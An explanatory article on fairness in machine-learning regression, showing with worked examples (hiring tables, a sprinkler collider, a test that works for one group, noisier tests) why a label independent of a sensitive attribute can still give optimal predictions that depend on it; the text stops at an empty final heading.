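# Why a label that is independent of a sensitive attribute does not give predictions that are independent of it

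## Background: independence, averages and what a regressor learns

A regressor is a function that predicts a number about a case from other facts about it, such as the price of a house from its size and address. A machine-learning system learns such a function from past cases for which the number, called the label, is on record. When the cases are people, the regressor's builders often want its predictions to be independent of a sensitive attribute such as gender or race. Training on a label that is independent of the attribute does not guarantee this.

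Suppose a company wants to predict how well applicants would do a job, and ability has exactly the same distribution among men and women. The company has mostly hired men, and its application form was developed around men's careers, so the form gives a good deal of information about a man's ability but rather little about a woman's. The best guess is therefore high for a man with an excellent form and low for a man with a poor one. For nearly every woman, the best guess is close to the overall average, because the form gives little reason to move away from it. The highest and lowest predictions therefore go almost entirely to men, even though ability has the same distribution in both groups. A company can get into this position without ill will. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, that it may simply have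 hired from one group in the past and so understand that group better.

Y stands for the label (here ability), A for the sensitive attribute, X for all the other features and f for the regressor.

### Independence and mean independence

Two variables are independent if knowing one does not change the whole distribution of the other. Ability Y is independent of gender A, written Y ⊥ A, if P(Y ≤ y | A = a), the share of group a with ability at or below y, is the same in every group for every level y. This condition is demanding because the groups must have the same share of very high values, very low values and everything in between.

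Conditional independence, U ⊥ V | W, means that U and V are independent among cases that share a value of W. For example, shoe size and vocabulary are correlated among schoolchildren because older children have bigger feet and know more words, but the correlation mostly disappears among children of the same age.

Mean independence is much weaker than independence, because it requires only that E[Y | A = a], the average of Y in group a, be the same for every group. Suppose half of group 0 scores 45 on a test and half scores 55, while half of group 1 scores 20 and half scores 80. Both groups average 50, so the score is mean independent of the group. But it is not independent of the group. With a pass mark of 70, half of group 1 passes and nobody in group 0 does, and anyone who sees a score of 80 knows it came from group 1. Mean independence can also hold in one direction only. If the groups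 are equally large, group 1 makes up half of all people but 100 per cent of those who scored 80, so the group is not mean independent of the score.

In the graduate textbook *Econometrics*, Hansen warns against looking only at averages, because they hide how spread out the values are. Real groups often differ in both average and spread. Among white American college graduates with 10 to 15 years of work experience in 2004, Hansen found that men earned more per hour than women on average ($27.22 against $20.73) and that men's wages were more spread out (standard deviation 12.1 against 10.5).

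If a variable takes only two values, such as 0 and 1, its average determines its whole distribution. A yes-or-no label is therefore independent of the sensitive attribute if its average is the same in every group. A prediction that can fall anywhere between 0 and 1 may have the same average in every group but a different distribution in each, which is much of the reason that an independent label does not give independent predictions.

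### Why least squares leads to an average

The usual way to train a regressor is to choose the function with the smallest mean squared error, E[(Y − f)²]. Suppose first that there are no inputs at all, so that everyone must receive the same guess c. Expanding the square gives

E[(Y − c)²] = Var(Y) + (E[Y] − c)²

and the right-hand side is smallest when c is the average of Y. With inputs, the same problem arises once for each value of the inputs, which is how MIT OpenCourseWare's *14.381 Class Notes* set it out. Imagine ten applicants with identical forms, five of ability 40 and five of ability 70. Guessing 55 for all of them costs a squared error of 225 per person. Guessing 60 costs 250, which is the same 225 plus the square of the 5 points by which the guess misses the average. None of the ten has ability 55, but 55 is still the best guess.

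The optimal regressor is therefore the conditional expectation, f*(x) = E[Y | X = x]: the average label among people with those inputs. Hansen's proof covers every case at once. Write e = Y − f*(X) for the error that remains. By construction e averages zero at each value of X, so when some other function g takes the place of f* the cross term drops out:

E[(Y − g(X))²] = E[e²] + E[(f*(X) − g(X))²]

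Any departure from the conditional expectation adds to the error, whatever the joint distribution of Y and X.

A regressor trained this way predicts the average label among people with the same inputs, so its predictions generally have a different distribution from the labels. Everyone's prediction is E[Y] when the inputs carry no information about Y, and equals their own Y when the inputs determine it. The variance of Y is the sum of the variance of the predictions and the average variance that remains among people with the same inputs. The more informative the inputs are about Y, the larger the variance of the predictions. In the hiring example, the form is more informative about men, so men's predictions spread further from the average.

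An attribute-aware regressor takes A as an input, and an attribute-blind one does not. The optimal attribute-aware regressor is E[Y | X, A], and the optimal attribute-blind one is E[Y | X]. Leaving A out does not remove its influence, because other features are usually correlated with it. Barocas and colleagues give the example of visits to the website Pinterest, which in the United States had a small correlation with being female. One such feature is weak evidence of a person's gender, but a whole browsing history contains many of them, and together they can be enough to guess gender accurately.

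In practice, training only approximates the conditional expectation, because data is limited and training considers only functions that the chosen type of model can express. But even the optimal regressor, which has neither limitation, can give predictions that are statistically dependent on the sensitive attribute when the label is independent of it.

### The tower property

Averaging a conditional expectation over some of its inputs gives back the coarser conditional expectation. For an attribute-aware regressor,

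E[ E[Y | X, A] | A ] = E[Y | A]

Probabilists call this the tower property or the law of iterated expectations. Hansen sums it up as "The smaller information set wins" and checks it with American wages. The mean log hourly wage was 3.07 for white men, 2.86 for black men and 3.03 for other men. Weighting these by the groups' shares of male workers (84, 8 and 8 per cent) gives 3.05, the mean for all men.

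An invented table with four cells shows what the property does and does not guarantee. Two groups have 100 applicants each. The label is 1 for applicants who can do the job and 0 for the rest, and the only feature is whether the application form looks strong or weak.

| Group | Form | Applicants | Able to do the job | Optimal prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | strong | 50 | 35 | 0.70 |
| 0 | weak | 50 | 15 | 0.30 |
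| 1 | strong | 20 | 14 | 0.70 |
| 1 | weak | 80 | 36 | 0.45 |

In each group 50 of the 100 applicants are able, so the label is independent of the group. The average prediction is 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.50 in group 0 and 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.50 in group 1. The averages are equal, as the tower property requires, but the distribution of predictions differs between the groups. Half of group 0 receives 0.70, compared with a fifth of group 1, and only members of group 0 receive 0.30.

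Bouabid, Fawkes and Sejdinovic (2023), in *Returning The Favour*, state the general result. If Y is independent of A, then

E[f*(X, A) | A] = E[ E[Y | X, A] | A ] = E[Y | A] = E[Y]

The first step substitutes the definition of the optimal regressor, the second applies the tower property, and the third uses the independence of the label. The third step needs only mean independence, and the conclusion is also only mean independence, so the average prediction is the same in every group. The rest of the distribution of predictions can still differ between groups, and Bouabid and colleagues give a formal counterexample to full independence.

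The second step also requires A to be an input. Without the group as an input, the regressor in the table gives all 130 applicants with weak forms the same prediction, 51/130 or about 0.39. The average prediction is then 0.55 in group 0 and 0.45 in group 1, so even the averages differ.

### The sprinkler and the rain

The best prediction of ability can use gender even when the two are unrelated, because both can influence a feature used to make the prediction. This causal structure is written Y → X ← A, where Y is the label (ability), A is the attribute (gender) and X is the feature. X is called a collider because the two arrowheads meet at it.

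Bouabid and colleagues use a classic illustration in which a sprinkler runs at random times and someone wants to infer from a wet pavement whether it has rained. Suppose that it rains on 20 per cent of days, that the sprinkler runs on half of all days regardless of the weather, and that either is enough to wet the pavement. Knowing only whether the sprinkler ran doesn't help in guessing the weather, since the chance of rain is 20 per cent either way. The pavement is wet on 60 per cent of days, and on those days the chance of rain is one in three. If the pavement is wet and the sprinkler was off, only rain can have wetted it, so the chance of rain is 100 per cent. If the sprinkler was on, the pavement would have been wet anyway, so the chance falls back to 20 per cent. The two causes are independent, but once their common effect is known, each gives information about the other.

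This is known as explaining away. The lecture slide *Explaining away*, which credits the computer scientist Judea Pearl, gives the example of a house that suddenly jumps. A truck or an earthquake could be the cause, and learning that there was an earthquake makes the truck less likely.

With rain as the label, the sprinkler as the attribute and the pavement as the feature, the optimal regressor predicts 0.2 on every day when the sprinkler runs. On other days it predicts 1 if the pavement is wet and 0 if it is dry, which also averages 0.2. The predictions of rain are therefore not independent of the sprinkler, even though rain itself is.

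Bouabid and colleagues apply the same structure to the climate, where carbon dioxide warms the Earth and airborne particles cool it. Carbon dioxide acts over a century and the particles over a week, so one can treat the strengths of their effects at a given moment as independent, yet both affect global temperature. Anyone who wants to infer the particles' effect from the temperature does better by also knowing the carbon dioxide's. In general, when inferring one cause from a collider, ignoring the other cause loses information. Where a test score or an application form reflects both ability and gender, a regressor that uses gender to interpret that evidence will usually have a smaller error than one that cannot, so training to reduce error favours using gender.

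### Criteria for a fair prediction

Researchers have proposed dozens of statistical definitions of fairness. Barocas and colleagues reduce them to essentially three, each a statement of independence or conditional independence. The table below lists these three and two closely related conditions. In it, S is the prediction, the value of f for a given person.

| Criterion | In symbols | In words |
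|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | S ⊥ A | Predictions have the same distribution in every group |
| Mean demographic parity | E[S given A = a] = E[S] | Predictions have the same average in every group |
| Equalised odds, or separation | S ⊥ A, given Y | Among people with the same label, predictions have the same distribution in every group |
| Sufficiency | Y ⊥ A, given S | Among people with the same prediction, labels have the same distribution in every group |
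| Calibration by group | E[Y given S = s, A = a] = s | In every group, people who receive the prediction s have an average label of s |

In the hiring table, demographic parity fails because 50 of 100 people in group 0 receive 0.70, but only 20 of 100 in group 1 do. Equalised odds also fails, because 35 of the 50 able people in group 0 receive 0.70, compared with 14 of the 50 in group 1. Calibration by group holds, since the prediction in each cell equals the share of applicants who can do the job. Sufficiency also holds, because 0.70 is the only prediction that both groups receive, and 70 per cent of its recipients in each group are able.

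Each criterion reflects a different idea of fair treatment. Demographic parity suits the view that all groups have an equal claim to what is being handed out. Barocas and colleagues object that a company could satisfy it by selecting people at the same rate from two groups, but carefully in one and carelessly in the other, which would give the second group a bad track record. Equalised odds allows for differences in merit and draws attention to who is harmed by mistakes, but it uses the label as the measure of merit, which is a poor idea if the label reflects past injustice. Under sufficiency, a prediction means the same thing whoever receives it.

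These definitions come mostly from work on yes-or-no decisions, where they can be checked by counting. Barocas and colleagues define calibration by group only for labels of 0 and 1, and the version in the table replaces their probability with an average. For real-valued predictions, the full criteria compare whole distributions, which are hard to estimate from data, so researchers have often compared averages instead. Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan (2020), in *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification*, warn that this can miss harmful differences, such as scores that vary more in one group than in another. They measured dependence on a scale from 0, where the criterion holds exactly, to 1, where it fails as badly as possible. When they simulated scores whose variance differed by group, the measure was 0.08 for demographic parity and 0.32 for equalised odds. In a comparison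 case built to be fair, both were within 0.01 of zero.

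## A measurement that works for only one group

Bouabid and colleagues use an example simple enough to solve by hand to show that independence can fail. Ability Y and the attribute A are independent, and each follows the standard normal distribution (average 0, variance 1). The only other feature is X, which equals Y when A is positive and 0 otherwise. For example, A could be age relative to the average, and X the score on a test that measures ability perfectly for applicants of above-average age but gives everyone else a 0. Half of all applicants are in the measured group (A > 0) and half are in the unmeasured group (A ≤ 0).

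### The optimal regressor and its predictions

In the measured group X equals Y, so the average ability of people with a given score is that score, and the optimal regressor returns Y exactly. In the unmeasured group everyone has the same score, which gives no information about ability. The best guess is therefore the average ability of the group, which is 0 because ability is independent of age. Together,

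f*(X, A) = Y if A > 0, and 0 if A ≤ 0

| | Measured group | Unmeasured group |
|---|---|---|
| Average label | 0 | 0 |
| Variance of labels | 1 | 1 |
| Share of labels above 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Average prediction | 0 | 0 |
| Variance of predictions | 1 | 0 |
| Share of predictions above 1 | 15.9% | 0% |
| Mean squared error | 0 | 1 |

Demographic parity fails about as badly as it can while the averages stay equal. If the company hires everyone with a prediction above 1, it hires 15.9 per cent of the measured group and nobody from the unmeasured group, although the same share of each group has ability above 1. If it lowers the threshold to −0.5, it hires 69.1 per cent of the measured group and everyone in the unmeasured group. An uninformative test therefore hurts a group if the company is selective, but helps it otherwise.

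The predictions depend on age because the test works for only one age group. They would be independent of age if the test worked for everyone or for nobody.

Comparing only average predictions would not reveal the dependence. The correlation between the prediction and A is also zero, because E[f*A] is the product of E[Y], which is 0, and the average of A counted only where it is positive. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (2026) proposes DPVar, a measure of how much the average prediction varies with the attribute, and it is zero here too. The paper justifies comparing averages on the grounds that a lender, for example, may want comparable average credit scores across groups without needing identical distributions. That is reasonable if the average is what matters to the people concerned, but much less reassuring if they need a score above some threshold.

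Equalised odds also fails. Of two applicants with ability 2, the one in the measured group receives a prediction of 2 and the other receives 0. The two groups' predictions differ at every level of ability except 0. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, 2018) measures such failures by the average distance between E[f | Y, A] and E[f | Y]. Here E[f | Y] is Y/2, since half the people at each level of ability receive Y and half receive 0. E[f | Y, A] is Y for the measured group and 0 for the other, so the distance is |Y|/2 for everyone, which averages about 0.40. The paper's corresponding measure for demographic parity, the average distance between E[f | A] and E[f], is 0.

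Sufficiency holds. Anyone with a prediction other than 0 is in the measured group and has exactly the predicted ability, so knowing their age would add nothing. Everyone who receives 0 is in the unmeasured group, except measured applicants with ability exactly 0, who have probability zero. Within the unmeasured group, ability has the same bell curve at every age, so age adds nothing there either.

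Calibration by group also holds. Liu and colleagues prove that the optimal attribute-aware regressor always satisfies it, along with a version of sufficiency that compares average labels. They work with labels of 0 and 1, but the proof uses only the tower property, so it carries over to other labels. The full version of sufficiency can fail for a real-valued label, because the labels of people with the same prediction may vary more in one group than in the other.

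### Hiding the attribute

Suppose the company removes age from the inputs. A score other than 0 still means that the test worked, so the regressor returns the score. A score of 0 means that the test almost certainly did not work, so the regressor returns the average ability of the unmeasured group, which is 0. Thus E[Y | X] = E[Y | X, A], and every applicant receives the same prediction as before.

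Although the score doesn't reveal anyone's exact age, it reveals whether they are above or below the average, which is enough for the regressor. *Classification* uses the term redundant encoding for features that carry the information in a sensitive attribute.

The result would be the same if the faulty test returned 7 instead of 0. In the training data, people with a score of 7 would have an average ability of 0, so the optimal regressor would predict 0 for them. A genuine score of exactly 7 has probability zero, so the blind regressor could still distinguish the groups.

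### The false step

Even if ability is independent of age, the best prediction of ability may depend on age. Constantinou and Dawid (2015), in *Extended Conditional Independence and Applications in Causal Inference*, list a similar rule that is valid, called decomposition: if A is independent of Y, then A is independent of every function of Y. For example, if ability is independent of age, then so are ability rounded to the nearest whole number and whether ability exceeds 1.

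But the rule about functions of Y does not apply to the optimal regressor, which is a function of X and A and in general not of Y. Although Y appears in the notation E[Y | X, A], the expectation averages over the possible values of Y, so the result depends only on X and A. In the example, someone with ability 2 gets a prediction of 2 or 0 depending on A, so ability alone does not determine the prediction.

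Predictions can depend on age even if ability is independent of age both overall and among people with the same score. The example with scores meets both conditions, since a score other than 0 gives the person's ability exactly, and among people with a score of 0 ability is unrelated to age. The sprinkler example meets only the first, because someone who already knows that the pavement is wet still learns about the rain from whether the sprinkler ran. In the example with scores, the predictions depend on age because the scores have a different distribution in each group. *An example of prediction which complies with Demographic Parity* (2020) makes the general point that the optimal blind regressor can still produce disparities if the distribution of the features differs between groups.

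### What carries over from the label

By the tower property, the average prediction of an attribute-aware regressor is E[Y] in every group when the label is independent of A. The spread of the predictions can still differ. Write e = Y − f* for the error. The variance of the label splits between predictions and errors within each group, just as it does overall:

Var(Y | A) = Var(f* | A) + E[e² | A]

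Independence of the label makes the left-hand side the same in every group, but the split between the two terms on the right can differ. It is 1 = 1 + 0 in the measured group and 1 = 0 + 1 in the unmeasured group. So when the label is independent of A, the optimal attribute-aware predictions have the same variance in two groups exactly when the mean squared error is the same in both.

Equal variances would still not be enough for demographic parity. *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (2019) describes a weaker requirement than full independence, requiring only that the average and possibly the variance of the prediction not depend on A. The faulty test would violate that requirement, but the following invented case would satisfy it. Half of each group can do the job, and the label is again 1 for those who can and 0 for the rest.

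| Group | Predictions | Average | Variance | Share above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 for 50%, 0.7 for 50% | 0.5 | 0.04 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 for 8%, 0.5 for 84%, 1 for 8% | 0.5 | 0.04 | 8% |

One optimal regressor can produce both rows. In group 0, the features sort everyone into two rough classes. In group 1, they identify a few people with certainty and give no information about the others.

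A theorem in economics determines exactly how different the groups can be. If a label has distribution G, its conditional mean can have any distribution that is a mean-preserving contraction of G, and no other. Economists call this conditional mean the posterior mean, the average that someone expects after seeing a signal. *Not Strassen's theorem* (Sinander, 2026) gives a complete proof of the result, which goes back in some form to Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya in 1929.

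F is a mean-preserving contraction of G if the average of φ under F is no larger than under G for every convex function φ, meaning one whose graph never bends downwards. Since φ(y) = y and φ(y) = −y are both convex, F and G must have equal averages. Since φ(y) = y² is also convex, F cannot have the larger variance. One direction of the theorem follows from Jensen's inequality, because the prediction is the average label among people with the same inputs, and a convex function of an average is never more than the average of the function. The other direction is harder to prove, because one must construct a feature that produces F for any given contraction F. Sinander does this for labels between 0 and 1, assuming that a source of randomness unrelated to the label is available, and any bounded label can be rescaled to that range.

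When the label is independent of A, it has the same distribution G in every group, and the theorem applies to each group separately. Each group's predictions can then follow any contraction of G, regardless of the other groups' predictions. The label therefore sets the same limit on how spread out the predictions can be in every group, but the actual spread can differ between groups. For a yes-or-no label, the limit hardly restricts the predictions. If half of each group is able, any distribution between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.5 is possible. Everyone in one group could receive 0.5 while the other group's predictions are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

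The limit also does not apply to the share of people above a bar, because that share is not the average of a convex function. With the bar at −0.5, 69.1 per cent of the unmeasured group have ability above the bar, but the whole group has predictions above it.

All of this assumes that the regressor has A as an input. Without A, even equal averages require a further condition. Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022) show in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* that the average prediction in each group matches the average label if A is among the inputs or Y is independent of A given the inputs. The faulty test meets the second condition, which is why hiding age left both averages at 0. The hiring table with strong and weak forms meets neither condition once the group is hidden, and its averages moved to 0.55 and 0.45.

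### When the label is independent only among similar people

Often a label is related to the attribute overall but unrelated to it among people who share some other characteristic W. Ability might depend on training, for example, and be independent of age among people with the same training. Bouabid and colleagues extend their result to this case. If Y ⊥ A | W and the regressor sees X, A and W, then

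E[f* | A, W] = E[ E[Y | X, A, W] | A, W ] = E[Y | A, W] = E[Y | W]

The second step uses the tower property, and the third uses the conditional independence. So among people with the same training, the average prediction is the same at every age.

The two groups' overall averages can still differ. Suppose ability averages 60 with training and 40 without it, and 70 per cent of the measured group have training but only 30 per cent of the unmeasured group do. Average ability and the average prediction are then both 54 in the measured group and 46 in the unmeasured group. Predictions can also be distributed differently among people with the same training, even when their average predictions match. If the test again works for only one group, trained applicants in the measured group each get a prediction equal to their own ability, while every trained applicant in the unmeasured group gets 60.

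W must be among the inputs. If the regressor's only inputs are the score and age, it predicts 46 for everyone in the unmeasured group, trained or not. The average prediction for trained applicants is then 60 in the measured group and 46 in the unmeasured group, although their abilities average 60 in both.

This requirement also explains why the result does not help with equalised odds. Any label is independent of A among people with the same label, because the label is constant among them. Setting W = Y would therefore give equal average predictions among equally able people, but the regressor would then take as an input the same label it is meant to predict.

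Bouabid and colleagues take W to contain the direct causes of Y and assume that no effect of Y influences A. This assumption is safe for age but less safe for an attribute such as neighbourhood, since ability can affect earnings, and earnings can affect where someone lives. Ability and neighbourhood could then be related even among people with the same training, which would make the premise Y ⊥ A | W false.

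### Conditions that are enough

Full demographic parity does follow if the features and the label are jointly independent of the attribute, (X, Y) ⊥ A, so that every combination of score and ability is equally common in every group. The rule Constantinou and Dawid call weak union then gives Y ⊥ A | X, so the optimal regressor depends only on X, even when it is given A. Decomposition gives X ⊥ A, so any function of X, including this regressor, is independent of A. The same two rules give equalised odds and sufficiency.

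Predictions can depend on A even when X and Y are each independent of A. For example, the faulty test could return a random number from the standard normal distribution for the unmeasured group instead of 0. Scores and ability would then each have the same distribution in both groups. But an attribute-aware regressor would still return X for the measured group and 0 for the unmeasured group, as in the original example, because only the measured group's scores carry information about ability.

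Hiding age helps this time. Someone who sees only the score cannot tell whether it reflects ability, so the optimal blind prediction is X/2, halfway between the score and 0. These predictions have the same distribution in both groups, so demographic parity holds in full. But equalised odds still fails, and now sufficiency does as well. Applicants with a score of 1 receive a prediction of 0.5, though their ability is exactly 1 in the measured group and averages 0 in the unmeasured group. The overall mean squared error rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

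A blind regressor's predictions are independent of A whenever X ⊥ A, because they are a function of X alone. This holds whatever the labels are and however the regressor was trained. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) states the same result for learned representations, the internal summaries of the features from which a model computes its predictions. If the representation has the same distribution in every group, demographic parity follows.

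X as a whole must be independent of A, and checking one feature at a time can miss a dependence. Suppose a form asks two yes-or-no questions, and half of each group answers yes to each. In one group people always give the same answer to both questions, and in the other they always give different answers. Neither answer alone gives any information about the group, but the two together identify it. Features that an optimal predictor doesn't need may depend on A, however. Ashurst and colleagues prove that if the features it needs are independent of A, some optimal predictor gives every group the same average prediction, even when the labels depend strongly on A.

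If the label depends on A, demographic parity makes some errors unavoidable. Suppose that 30 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of another are able, and that a yes-or-no rule accepts the same share of both. Accepting 30 per cent means wrongly rejecting at least 20 per cent of the second group, and accepting 50 per cent means wrongly accepting at least 20 per cent of the first. In general, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their shares of able people, and *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* points out that all of these errors may fall on one group. When the label is independent of A, this lower bound is zero. Demographic parity can still reduce accuracy, as it does with the random scores, but the loss then comes from features that are more informative about one group than about the other.

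## A test that is noisier for one group

Many real tests are more accurate for one group than for another, though few are perfect for one and useless for the other. Economists study this as statistical discrimination. Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, describe it as using visible characteristics, such as race or gender, as proxies for relevant ones that a decision-maker cannot see. An employer without prejudice can discriminate this way by trying to make the best prediction.

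In an early model by the economist Edmund Phelps (1972), an employer sees a test score, which equals a worker's ability plus a random error, and sets each worker's pay equal to their expected ability given the score. For most of the paper, Phelps assumed that the errors were equally large for black and white workers but that ability varied more among black workers. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, objected that this would make the test a better guide to ability for black workers than for white workers, whereas researchers had found that the Scholastic Aptitude Test, an American college entrance exam, predicted grades less well for black students. They preferred to give both groups the same distribution of ability, so that the label (ability) is independent of the attribute (race), and to make the test noisier for black workers.

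### Shrinking scores towards the average

Suppose ability Y follows the standard normal distribution in each of two equally large groups, and the test score is X = Y + noise. The noise is normal with mean zero and is unrelated to ability. Its variance is 0.25 in the precise group and 1 in the noisy group.

When ability and score are jointly normal, the conditional expectation is a straight line, with a slope equal to their covariance divided by the variance of the score. The covariance is just Var(Y), because the noise is unrelated to ability. The optimal attribute-aware regressor is therefore

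f*(X, A) = γX, where γ = Var(Y) / (Var(Y) + noise variance)

Test theorists call γ the reliability of the test. Here it is 1/1.25 = 0.8 in the precise group and 1/2 = 0.5 in the noisy group. An applicant with a score of 2 gets a prediction of 1.6 in the precise group but only 1 in the noisy group, where a high score is more likely to be partly luck. Low scores also count for less in the noisy group, where a score of −2 gives a prediction of −1 instead of −1.6.

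Since Var(Y) = 1, the variance of the scores is 1/γ, and the variance of the predictions is γ² × 1/γ = γ. The predictions in each group are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance γ.

| | Precise group | Noisy group |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of scores | 1.25 | 2 |
| Variance of predictions (γ) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Mean squared error (1 − γ) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Share with ability above 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
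| Share with prediction above 1 | 13.2% | 7.9% |
| Share with prediction above 2 | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Share with prediction above −1 | 86.8% | 92.1% |

A company that hires everyone with a prediction above 1 hires from the precise group at 1.7 times the rate of the noisy group. With a cut-off of 2, the ratio is more than five. With a cut-off below the average, the company hires from the noisy group at the higher rate, and the same reversal occurred with the faulty test. The faulty test is the extreme case, in which γ is 1 in one group and 0 in the other.

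Competition for jobs widens the gap. Fang and Moro describe a model by Cornell and Welch in which employers receive more signals about one group's productivity than about the other's. As the number of applicants per job grows, the probability that the better-measured group fills every job approaches one.

The predictions are calibrated within each group, but they do not satisfy sufficiency. Among applicants with the same prediction, the variance of ability is 0.2 in the group the test measures more precisely and 0.5 in the other.

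### Hiding the group

A blind regressor does not know which γ to apply, so its prediction is a mixture:

E[Y | X = x] = w(x) × 0.8x + (1 − w(x)) × 0.5x

Here w(x) is the share of people with score x who belong to the precise group. By Bayes' rule, the odds that such a person is in the precise group are the ratio of the two groups' bell curves at x:

w(x) / (1 − w(x)) = 1.265 × exp(−0.15x²)

Near the average score, 56 per cent of people belong to the precise group. At a score of 3, only 25 per cent do, because extreme scores come mostly from the noisy group.

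The blind prediction reaches 1 at a score of about 1.56. In the precise group, 8.1 per cent of people score above that, compared with 13.5 per cent in the noisy group. Hiding the group therefore reverses the gap at the same cut-off.

Noise spreads out the scores but narrows the aware predictions. The noisy group has more of the highest scores, but the aware regressor discounts its scores so heavily that it has fewer of the highest predictions. A blind regressor must give equal scores the same prediction, so the noisy group also has more of the highest predictions. To get a prediction above 1 from the aware regressor, an applicant needs a score above 1.25 in the precise group and above 2 in the noisy group. With the blind regressor, the threshold is 1.56 for everyone, although people with that score have an average ability of 1.25 in the precise group and 0.78 in the noisy group.

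Hiding the group raises the overall mean squared error from 0.35 to about 0.38. The average prediction is still 0 in both groups because the distributions are symmetric, so the predictions for scores of x and −x cancel out. This happens even though neither of the conditions that Ashurst and colleagues give for it holds.

If the noise had the same variance in both groups, full demographic parity would hold, because score and ability together would be independent of the group. But equal noise can still produce different average errors when the groups' labels have different distributions. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (Khani and Liang, 2019) gives an example in which the groups average 1 and 4, the overall average is 2, and everyone's feature has the same noise. A linear regressor that does not use the group as an input pulls all predictions towards 2, overestimating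 the lower group by 0.27 on average and underestimating the higher group by 0.55. Adding the group as an input removes both average errors, but then people with the same true features receive different predictions.

Khani and Liang also added noise to three real datasets, on crime rates, law students' grades and school pupils' grades. The noise increased the differences in error between groups mainly where the groups' distributions differed. Male and female law students had similar distributions, and the noise had little effect on the difference in error between them.

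### Selecting a fixed number of people

Employers and colleges often have a fixed number of places to fill. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways to choose applicants. One ranks them by raw score, and the other by expected ability given their score and group. If there are places for fewer than half of the applicants, ranking by raw score selects a smaller share of the group with precise scores than of the group with noisy scores, and ranking by expected ability does the opposite. Both gaps reverse if there are places for more than half.

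In the example, ranking by raw score is the same as ranking by the blind prediction, because the prediction always rises with the score. When the noise differs greatly between groups, a higher score can get a lower prediction. Suppose one group's scores are exact and the other's have a noise variance of 100. A score of 10 then almost certainly comes from the noisy group, so the best blind prediction is about 0.1, while for a score of 2 it is about 1.2.

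With places for 10 per cent of all applicants, the aware ranking selects 12.6 per cent of the precise group and 7.4 per cent of the noisy group. Ranking by raw score swaps the two percentages, and the swap is exact when the groups are equally large. Both rankings would fail the four-fifths rule, an American guideline that one group's selection rate should be at least 80 per cent of the other's.

Emelianov and colleagues prove that selecting the same share of each group always raises the average ability of those selected, compared with ranking by raw score. In the example it rises from 1.36 to 1.41, because the company replaces lucky members of the noisy group with more able members of the precise group. The aware ranking does slightly better, at 1.42. If the company first draws up a shortlist and then learns everyone's true ability, equal shares on the shortlist can reduce quality for some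 shortlist sizes, though by much less than they raise it for others.

The effect of a quota depends on the rule it replaces. In *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance*, Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2021) advise policymakers to find out first whether selection uses group identity. If it does, a quota for a selective job brings in more people from the group with the noisier test and lowers expected quality. If it does not, the same quota brings in fewer of them and raises expected quality.

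### Adding or dropping a test

A company with several tests can combine them. Garg, Li and Monachou (2020), in *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access*, a paper they revised in June 2026, model a college that does so and knows each applicant's group. They measure each test by its precision, which is 1 divided by its noise variance. If the errors are independent, precisions add up, and with Var(Y) = 1 the reliability of the whole application is

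γ = total precision / (1 + total precision)

The precisions in the example are 4 and 1, which again gives reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5. Adding a second test with a noise variance of 1 for everyone raises the total precisions to 5 and 2, and the reliabilities to 0.83 and 0.67. The share with a prediction above 1 rises from 13.2 to 13.7 per cent in the precise group and from 7.9 to 11.0 per cent in the noisy group. The second test is equally accurate for everyone, but it helps the noisy group more because less was known about its members before.

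One argument for keeping standardised tests in college admissions is that colleges may know how to read a transcript or a recommendation from a familiar private school but not from a little-known public one. Garg and colleagues quote a University of California report that found test scores more predictive for students from underrepresented groups. But if the test is much noisier for those students, dropping it can narrow the gap.

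Requiring a test also excludes people who have not taken it. Garg and colleagues cite an estimate that for every ten poor students who score as college-ready on the SAT or ACT, another five would do so but take neither exam. In their model, dropping the test increases the share of disadvantaged students admitted only if few enough of them have access to it. In simulations based on data from the University of Texas at Austin, dropping the test improved every measure of merit and fairness in some realistic cases and worsened every one in others.

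If a test gives everyone in one group a score that is too low by the same amount, the college can correct the scores by adding the missing points back, as long as it knows who is in the group. It cannot remove random noise this way, because it does not know whose score was too high and whose was too low.

Garg and colleagues also prove that the students a selective college admits from the noisy group are less skilled on average than those it admits from the precise group. With a cut-off of 1 in the example, average ability among those selected is 1.45 in the precise group and 1.32 in the noisy group. Someone who compared only these averages might wrongly conclude that the company used a lower cut-off for the noisy group, even though it required an expected ability of at least 1 from everyone.

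### When people respond to the test

So far ability has been fixed, but people can raise it through training or study. Fang and Moro describe a model by Lundberg and Startz in which workers choose how much to invest in their ability and employers pay them their predicted productivity. A one-point gain in ability raises expected pay by only γ points, so members of the noisy group have less reason to invest. They end up less productive and worse paid on average, even though both groups started with the same distribution of talent. A noisier test can therefore make the label itself depend on the group. If employers may not use the group when setting wages, both groups invest equally.

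Competition for a fixed prize can have the opposite effect. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (Emelianov, Gast and Loiseau, 2022) models candidates who choose their effort when a decision-maker who knows their group will select a fixed share of them. If effort is equally hard for everyone and the prize is large, the group with the noisier test works harder and the other group is underrepresented. If effort is easier for one group, for example because its members can afford preparatory courses, that group is overrepresented whichever group has the noisier test. If the prize is small and there are few places, the group with the noisier test is underrepresented, as it is when ability is fixed. When people can prepare, it is therefore hard to predict from test accuracy alone which group will be underrepresented.

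### Is it discrimination?

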